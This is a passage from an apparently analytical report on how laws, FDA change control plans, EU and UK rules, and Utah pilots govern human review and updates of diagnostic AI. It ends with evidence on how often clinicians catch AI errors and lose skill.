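Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, comes closest to requiring review of diagnostic AI output. It allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI, consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

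The practitioner must carry out the review personally, but the duty applies only to records. A draft radiology report written by software clearly counts as a record. It is less clear whether a risk score does if it appears on a screen and influences the doctor but is never saved. The statute doesn't require the practitioner to form an opinion before seeing the output or to understand how the software reached it. It also doesn't mention new versions, so the duty is the same before and after an update, whether or not the doctor knows about the update.

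California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter but covers a different decision. It applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The insurer must ensure that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, makes the determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. SB 1120 places no duty on a radiologist who uses software to read a scan.

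SB 1120 requires insurers to periodically review a software tool's performance, use and outcomes, and to revise them to maximise accuracy and reliability. This encourages updates, but the statute does not require insurers to tell the reviewing physicians about them. Maryland's 2025 law on insurers' use of AI has a similar provision but requires the review at least every quarter.

Other states define the reviewer's role differently. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This limit is weaker than the federal exemption's, which addresses relying *primarily* on software, because a director could give an AI recommendation most of the weight without relying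 on it solely. Illinois' 2025 law on AI in psychotherapy forbids licensed professionals from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations without their review and approval.

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, health facilities and practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

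Of these laws, only California's and Maryland's insurer laws address changes to the software, and neither requires reviewers to learn about those changes. The omission can be defended on the grounds that a doctor who actually decides from the patient's history and condition doesn't need to know which version produced the recommendation. That defence works better for a physician who examines a disputed insurance claim from the beginning than for a radiologist with a long list of scans, because the software's marks help direct the radiologist's attention.

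### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply to manufacturers and don't require a clinician to review each output. As in the United States, the clinician's role depends largely on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the software.

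The MHRA has been reconsidering this framework. In September 2025 it launched a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. In its call for evidence, which opened that December, the commission asked how to keep patients safe as AI systems change after release and how to divide responsibility among companies, healthcare organisations and individual professionals.

The UK's review duty for imaging comes from radiation safety law. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 oblige the employer, usually an NHS trust or private provider, to ensure that each exposure leads to a recorded clinical evaluation. Employers entitle particular people to carry out such tasks. This requirement would be an obstacle to Nash and colleagues' proposal for autonomous chest X-ray reports. The duty covers X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, but not MRI, ultrasound or photographs of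 the retina, which involve no ionising radiation. The duty predates modern diagnostic AI and contains no rule on software versions.

Two NHS clinical safety standards, in their 2018 versions, apply to modifications and updates of health software as well as to its first installation. DCB0129 covers the software's maker, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it. The maker and the organisation must each have a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, and each must record hazards and set out the case that the software is safe to use.

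DCB0160 therefore gives a hospital a duty that applies again after each update, which Article 26 does not expressly do. The duty falls on the organisation, though, so a radiologist may still receive no training on the new version. The hospital can also assess an update only if it knows about it, and a supplier that replaces a model on its own servers may leave no visible sign of the change.

### Utah's pilots: review that loosens by count

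Utah is testing a different approach, in which the review duty expires after a set number of cases. The state signs regulatory mitigation agreements that relax certain rules for companies testing AI under supervision. Its pilots cover prescriptions, but these depend on diagnosis too. Software that renews a blood pressure drug has to detect when the patient's condition has changed enough to need a doctor. Software that issues a new acne prescription must first distinguish acne from conditions that resemble it. Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot, says its service in Norway detected thousands of serious skin conditions among more than 50,000 patients.

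The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 eligible drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review and verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system may prescribe by itself, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

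About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's public page on the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents up to that point. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with the supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

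Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in a letter of 20 April 2026. State officials replied the next day that they vet each company's safety plan and consult specialists in the relevant field, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. In a separate pilot, Legion Health is testing automated renewals in mental health care. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such 12-month trials as a way to gather evidence before changing state law permanently.

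Nolla's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions, though only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages of physician review that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. A physician then checks a weekly sample.

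Setting a fixed number of cases to review makes it predictable when oversight will relax, but it gives limited evidence about rare errors. If a physician reviews 100 independent cases and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The limit falls to about 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.6% after 500. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Reviewing a 10% sample is also slow to reveal a new problem. The system would have to issue about 22 faulty prescriptions before reviewers had a 90% chance of sampling at least one, and they would still have to recognise the fault.

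These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. If Nolla replaced its model after the 450th patient, physicians would have seen only 50 of the new model's decisions before review dropped to a weekly sample. Evidence from the old model would help only if someone had shown that the two models behave alike on the cases that matter.

Utah's public page on Doctronic doesn't mention model changes, so patients and doctors can't learn from it whether a new version restarts the count. The thresholds reported for Nolla refer to numbers of patients, not versions. Either agreement could contain a more detailed term on updates, and the AI policy office may require changes to the Doctronic pilot if it observes risks. Publishing the answer matters more for a rule that loosens with experience than for a fixed rule, because the only justification for less review is the record of the model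 that was reviewed.

### Duties and updates compared

| Law, standard or pilot | Who owes the duty | What satisfies it | Treatment of new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (devices from August 2028) | Maker | A design that lets people understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (devices from August 2028) | Hospital | Assigning competent, trained overseers; following instructions; monitoring | Not mentioned, but the duties continue throughout use |
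| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner | Reviewing records created with AI and telling patients about its use | Not mentioned |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer | Having a licensed professional decide on medical necessity | Periodic review and revision of the tool; no duty to inform reviewers |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurer's medical director | Reviewing each medical-necessity denial with independent judgement | Not mentioned |
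| Illinois law on AI in psychotherapy | Licensed professional | Reviewing and approving AI treatment plans and recommendations | Not mentioned |
| UK radiation regulations 2017 | Employer | Ensuring a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure | Not mentioned |
| NHS standard DCB0160 | Organisation deploying the software | Assessing hazards under a clinical safety officer | Applies the process again to modifications and updates |
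| Utah, Doctronic | Company, under its agreement with the state | Physician review of the first 250 renewals per drug class, then a sample of about 10% | Not mentioned on the state's public page |
| Utah, Nolla Health | Company, under its agreement with the state | Physician approval for 100 patients, later review up to the 500th, then a weekly sample | Reported thresholds count patients, not versions |

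## Which updates can a maker release without a new regulatory review?

In the United States, a maker can update a regulated diagnostic device without a new FDA review if the change is too minor to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can also release a more important change if the FDA authorised it in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Other changes generally need a new FDA review before release.

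### The default US rule

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most diagnostic software reaches the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change in intended use. For devices that need full premarket approval, mostly those with the highest risk, the maker generally needs FDA's agreement to any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

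The maker initially decides whether a change needs a new review. If it concludes that a change to a 510(k) device isn't significant, it records the change in its own quality system and releases it. Retraining is hard to classify this way because it is usually meant to change performance. The rule applies only to makers, so a hospital submits nothing to FDA when it buys a new scanner or chooses another alarm threshold from the range the maker offers.

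### What a change control plan contains

FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of device, with or without AI. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows FDA to clear a plan for a 510(k) device if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A maker therefore can't get an inadequate product cleared by promising to improve it later.

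FDA's guidance document *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, gives the details for AI. FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts. That version also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, and officials stressed in a webinar that plans are "fully optional" (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). A maker without a plan can keep filing a submission for each significant change.

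The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to release updates, whether staff or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes acceptance criteria that the maker fixes in advance. In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

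### An invented retraining, from plan to release

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to inspect. The software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 80%. Radiologists complain about false marks, so the company wants to retrain the model on newer images. The FDA has authorised the following plan along with the device.

| Part of the plan | What the company has committed to |
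|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining at most twice a year on the same type of X-ray and the same patient population, with one version for all hospitals. The aim is fewer false marks without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. |
| Protocol: data | A test set of 1,000 X-rays with a nodule and 2,000 without, from hospitals that supplied no training images. Developers can't see it. |
| Protocol: retraining | Retraining starts once the company has 20,000 new images. Only the model's weights change. |
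| Protocol: acceptance thresholds | For sensitivity, the 95% confidence interval for the change must stay above −3 percentage points. For specificity, it must stay above zero. Sensitivity on images from portable machines must be at least 80%. |
| Protocol: release | New performance figures in the labelling, a release note, monitoring of complaints, and a way to restore the old version. |
| Impact assessment | The main risk is that a model trained to make fewer marks will overlook faint nodules. The sensitivity thresholds are meant to control it. |

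The company's first attempt reaches only 76% sensitivity on images from portable machines, so the company has to record the failure and can't release that version. It retrains with more images from portable machines and tests again on a new test set of the same size. It uses a new set because developers who keep testing on the same images gradually learn what passes, and FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

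The second attempt marks 885 of the 1,000 X-rays with a nodule, against 880 for the old version. It marks 40 that the old version missed and misses 35 that the old version marked. The gain is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +2.2, so the lower end is above the −3 threshold. (For these paired results, the standard error is the square root of 40 + 35 − 5²/1,000, divided by 1,000, or about 0.87 points.) Among the 2,000 X-rays without a nodule, the new version leaves 1,680 unmarked, up from 1,600. It removes 180 false marks and adds 100. Specificity rises by 4 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.6. Sensitivity on portable images is now 83%, and the company can release the update without asking FDA.

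For later updates, FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, the device could lose one percentage point of sensitivity at every update and still pass, falling from 88% to 82% after six updates. To guard against a similar decline from one company's device to another's, the U.S. Code requires a competitor that uses the device as its predicate to compare its product with the version FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan.

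Makers have released diagnostic updates in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. It reports that the new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity. Before deploying the update, the company also had to confirm that it was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

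A maker that departs from its plan can no longer rely on it to release updates without a new review. FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell and subject to seizure.

### Changes that don't fit in a plan

Section 515C requires planned changes to keep the device within its intended use. With few exceptions, FDA also expects them to stay within the indications for use, the conditions and patients the device is for. The agency says most changes to the indications would be hard to assess in advance. FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including these four.

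| Device | Change the maker can release under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a preset margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use on smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
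| Triage of X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes | Retraining for higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In most of these cases, the change in the last column needs a submission because the maker had not included it in the plan. FDA doesn't rule out putting any of these changes in a plan, but it says some changes may be unsuitable for a plan on any device, without listing them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, warns makers not to read a plan as blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The limit on replacement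 would matter to a maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model, since the supplier may replace the model on its own schedule.

A maker would almost certainly need a new submission to change its software from assisting a clinician to acting alone, although FDA's guidance doesn't say so directly or give an example of this change. The closest example is the skin lesion software, whose maker wants to let patients use it without a professional. FDA says this would introduce many new risks that the plan did not address. Removing the radiologist from the use of software that reads medical images would raise much the same problem. It would also conflict with the intended use of a medical image analyser, which by regulation does not replace a radiologist's review.

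Smaller shifts in the clinician's role are harder to classify. If retraining made the nodule software mark so few X-rays that radiologists began to treat unmarked ones as normal, they would be using an assistive tool to screen out X-rays. The maker would still have followed its plan, and the software's stated intended use would be the same.

### What makers have to tell users

FDA recommends that the labelling of a device with a plan tell users that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should add to the labelling a description of the change, the current performance, the data behind it and how the company will inform users. FDA also gives example questions for makers to consider when writing a plan. They include how the version will appear when a user looks at an output, whether users can opt out of an update or read the new labelling before it, and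 whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data and report any clinically meaningful differences. These questions are only prompts, and a maker may have good reasons to answer no.

Makers of one type of device are legally required to describe their changes. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that took effect in June 2026, covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The labelling must include a version history, a description of the changes made so far with current performance, and an explanation of how the maker will inform users. The first such device was Caption Health's program for estimating ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

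In the same order, FDA lists misunderstanding of changes as a health risk because it could lead to misuse and wrong diagnosis or treatment. Its controls for that risk are documentation, risk management by the maker, and labelling. The order doesn't require makers to train users again or check that they understand the change.

Makers often plan to tell users about updates by revising the manual. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues studied public information on the plans of AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 74% of the plans included a way of notifying users. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software itself, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release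 notes. Only about a quarter of all the devices with plans therefore had a publicly described on-screen notice. A radiologist is more likely to see that than a revised manual, which may reach only the hospital's purchasing or IT department.

### Testing the model or testing it with clinicians

FDA doesn't generally ask makers to test each planned update with clinicians. In its list of questions for makers, FDA asks whether database testing is enough, or whether a user needs to interact with the device to assess performance or address a clinical risk. It also asks how the maker may need to address clinical usability. A maker can answer that database testing is enough, and FDA can accept or reject that answer when it reviews the plan.

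If the tests in the plan cover only part of the original testing, FDA recommends that the maker describe the difference and justify it. Suppose FDA had cleared the nodule software based on a study in which radiologists read X-rays with and without it. A plan to test updates only on stored images would leave out the radiologists, and the company would have to explain why that was acceptable. It might argue that software that makes fewer errors will help radiologists at least as much as the earlier version did. That is plausible if the new errors resemble the old ones, but average sensitivity and specificity don't show whether they do.

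### How many devices have plans

Plans are still uncommon but are becoming more common. Dabek and colleagues found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%. For April to June 2026, the consultancy Innolitics found that 12 of 86 authorisations mentioned a plan, or 14%. The two counts used different methods, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Even basic facts about predetermined change control plans are hard to establish from public records. Eglovitch reports that FDA authorised the first plan in the study in the third quarter of 2023, but FDA's order dates Caption Health's authorisation to February of that year, so the count may have missed at least one device. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans,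 22 of them cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, FDA's database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand.

That preprint also scored how fully the public summaries described each plan. The average score was 5 out of 8, and some devices scored zero. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a preset level of drift that would trigger retraining. Makers may have given FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital can't use them to judge when its software is likely to change.

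None of these counts identifies an authorised device that keeps learning in use. FDA says it will consider plans for software to update automatically, and suggests that makers set firm limits on the range of such updates. It calls this an evolving area and advises makers to discuss their plans with the agency before submitting them. The plans in the radiology preprint mostly covered retraining, compatibility with more equipment, and algorithm optimisation.

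### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act instead requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification" (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. These provisions will apply to most diagnostic software from August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk rules.

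An update that the maker planned can therefore avoid a new assessment in the EU, as it can in the United States. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a maker must define its planned changes. A maker might list a retraining schedule with numerical thresholds, or write only that it will retrain the model from time to time to maintain accuracy. The second description would give an assessor little to check, and assessors in different countries could judge it differently.

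Makers must also satisfy separate medical device rules, which have no exact equivalent of a substantial modification. Device law deals with changes mainly through the maker's quality system and oversight by its notified body. The EU's main guidance on significant changes covers only older products still on sale under transitional rules. So a change could fall within the plan a maker made for the AI Act and still need its notified body's attention under device law.

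### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 predate change control plans. A maker whose software has a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, must tell that body about any substantial change it plans. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class assess their own changes. In 2023, the UK regulator joined FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change control plans, but these aren't law.

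### Faster updates or more review?

Makers argue that review before each change keeps better software from patients. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, including earlier clearance of a similar product by the same maker. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company as calling current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". Delay can do harm when a device's performance has already declined. In London, Google's mammography system recommended recall for more than twice as many women as the human reader did, until the team moved its threshold. A US company that found the same fault in a marketed product might have to wait for FDA before correcting it, unless it had planned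 for the correction.

Critics replied that the exemption would cover much more than updates. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, warned that it would let entirely new products into clinics without review, including ones with new architectures and data sources. The National Center for Health Research, in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), pointed to older detection software for mammograms, which clinics adopted widely before good evidence existed. A large later study found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection. The center also argued that routine testing after release can't replace review, because too many patients could be harmed before anyone noticed a problem.

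FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release among FDA's reasons. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports a more specific reason. Over several years, FDA had put on hold every submission under one product code for detection software, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had an authorised product. A hold shows that FDA wanted better evidence, but it doesn't show that the device would have harmed anyone.

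The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily detect from the images any change that affected safety. According to Carey, FDA replied that a patient's true state is often unknown when the software gives its answer. Without a biopsy, a doctor can't be certain whether a mark on a mammogram is a true or a false positive. This reasoning applies equally to an update under a PCCP, since radiologists would have the same difficulty noticing that a new version performs worse.

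FDA directed makers towards change control plans as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims, and Harrison.ai's response, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, praised them. The plans are a reasonable compromise for changes that a maker can foresee and measure. Their low uptake suggests that makers find them difficult or not worth the effort, and Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

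In the 2019 *Science* article *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, Babic and colleagues called the choice between freezing a medical algorithm and letting it change the "update problem". They argued that regulators should focus less on plans for future changes and more on continuous monitoring of risk. FDA has since asked for both, but the public record of the plans contains much more about the changes than about the monitoring.

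### Two gaps in the rules

Updates to decision support software that meets the four criteria for exemption face no premarket control, because the default rule and section 515C apply only to devices. The maker of an exempt tool that lists possible diagnoses can replace its model without a test set, an acceptance threshold or a version history, provided the new version still meets the criteria. In practice, the same is true of a device for which FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. Federal device law does not give clinicians who use such software a right to know when the basis of its advice has changed.

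The other gap affects regulated devices. A permitted update can change many outputs without anyone reconsidering what the clinician has to do. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn over time when to trust a system and where it is weak, and that this knowledge can still reflect the old version after an update. They propose telling users only about changes above a set threshold.

In the invented example, the new nodule software passed every test in its plan, but it missed 35 nodules that the old version had marked and put 100 false marks on X-rays where the old version had put none. Radiologists who had learned to dismiss the old false marks would now see unfamiliar ones, and those who relied on the software to mark a certain kind of faint nodule might no longer get that mark. The company would have to publish the new sensitivity and specificity, but it would not have to check whether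 radiologists still caught the software's mistakes.

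## How often do clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

In the studies where the rate can be calculated, clinicians corrected from about a fifth to about three quarters of the software's mistakes. The rate depended on the task, the clinicians' experience and the form of the advice. Most of the evidence comes from test cases, in which a wrong answer couldn't harm a patient.

Two rates describe how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. The wrong override rate is the share of its right outputs that the clinician changes to wrong ones. Suppose software reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A radiologist who corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but replaces 9 of its right answers with wrong ones has a catch rate of 40% and a wrong override rate of 10%. The final reports are right for 85 scans, compared with 90 if the radiologist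 had accepted every output. Many studies publish only the clinicians' average accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate either rate.

### Experiments with false advice before 2025

Clinicians accepted wrong computer advice long before modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study in which computers wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies they caught about 75% of the errors. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

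Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. When it was right, all three groups were correct about 80% of the time.

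Those catch rates are low partly because of the study's design. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a radiologist could reject an incorrect suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without software that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the software marked a harmless variation, inexperienced readers called the vessels unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings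 per group, the study is too small to show that false marks don't affect experts.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They assessed two patients without AI, to set a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models, and some clinicians also saw an explanation of what the model had relied on.

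Jabbour and colleagues reported that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Explanations didn't restore the lost accuracy, even though they showed that biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had the evidence they needed to distrust the predictions but mostly didn't use it. The accuracy figures are averages over all the cases, so they don't measure how often clinicians caught the model's mistakes.

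### Trials with language models in 2025 and 2026

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with errors deliberately added to three of the six cases. Physicians given the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered ones. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

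The catch rate can be estimated roughly by assuming that both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors and that the other three were no harder. The whole difference between the groups would then come from half the cases, so the difference on those cases would be twice as large. Under these assumptions, physicians overcame the planted errors between 54% and 62% of the time, depending on whether the adjusted or the raw difference is used.

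Training didn't make the physicians in this trial immune to the software's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT-4o with stronger models, but this matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own mistakes. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and sources from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Llama-4 Scout is an open-weight model, so a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep it at one version, but newer open-weight models have since overtaken it.

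When a physician began with the right answer and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. The published counts imply that both started out wrong in another 44 cases, and that no physician found the right answer in any of them. The catch rate over all 92 wrong outputs is therefore 34%. The assistant was right in the other 644 decisions, and physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, a wrong override rate of 10%. In most of the 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not change it.

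*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

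When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis that was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases. They repeated a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, and a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% when it gave a ranked list. Radiologists therefore repeated errors most often with the list, even though the FDA regards a list as leaving the clinician a choice. The comparison rests on few cases, because the first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with the reasoning.

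The table lists the rates that these studies support. The rates for Spitzer and colleagues are upper limits, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still miss the right one.

| Study | Software | Catch rate | Wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram study in *Black Box Warning* | Older computer readings | About 75% | Unknown |
| Dratsch and colleagues, from least to most experienced | Simulated; no real model | 20%, 25%, 46% | 20%, 19%, 18% |
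| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, from least to most experienced | Aneurysm detection software | 23%, 47%, 63% (false marks only) | Unknown |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors; superseded | Roughly 54% to 62% | About 10% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout; superseded | 34% | 10% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4; superseded | At most 75% (single diagnosis), 70% (reasoning), 37% (list) | Unknown |

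Results in live care may differ from these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans in the notes did not differ significantly between doctors who had the help and those who didn't. This counts against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not examine how doctors responded to wrong assessments, so it doesn't show how often they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

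### Missed findings and loss of skill

Software can also mislead by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of 10 readers from the UK's breast screening service. For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software's marks and 39% with them. The 60 examinations contained far more software errors than would occur in a real clinic, but the drop suggests that readers took an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there.

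To catch something the software missed, a clinician has to search the image as if the software weren't there. That skill may decline if clinicians usually work with the software. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID, a program that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The centres then switched the program on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

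The doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

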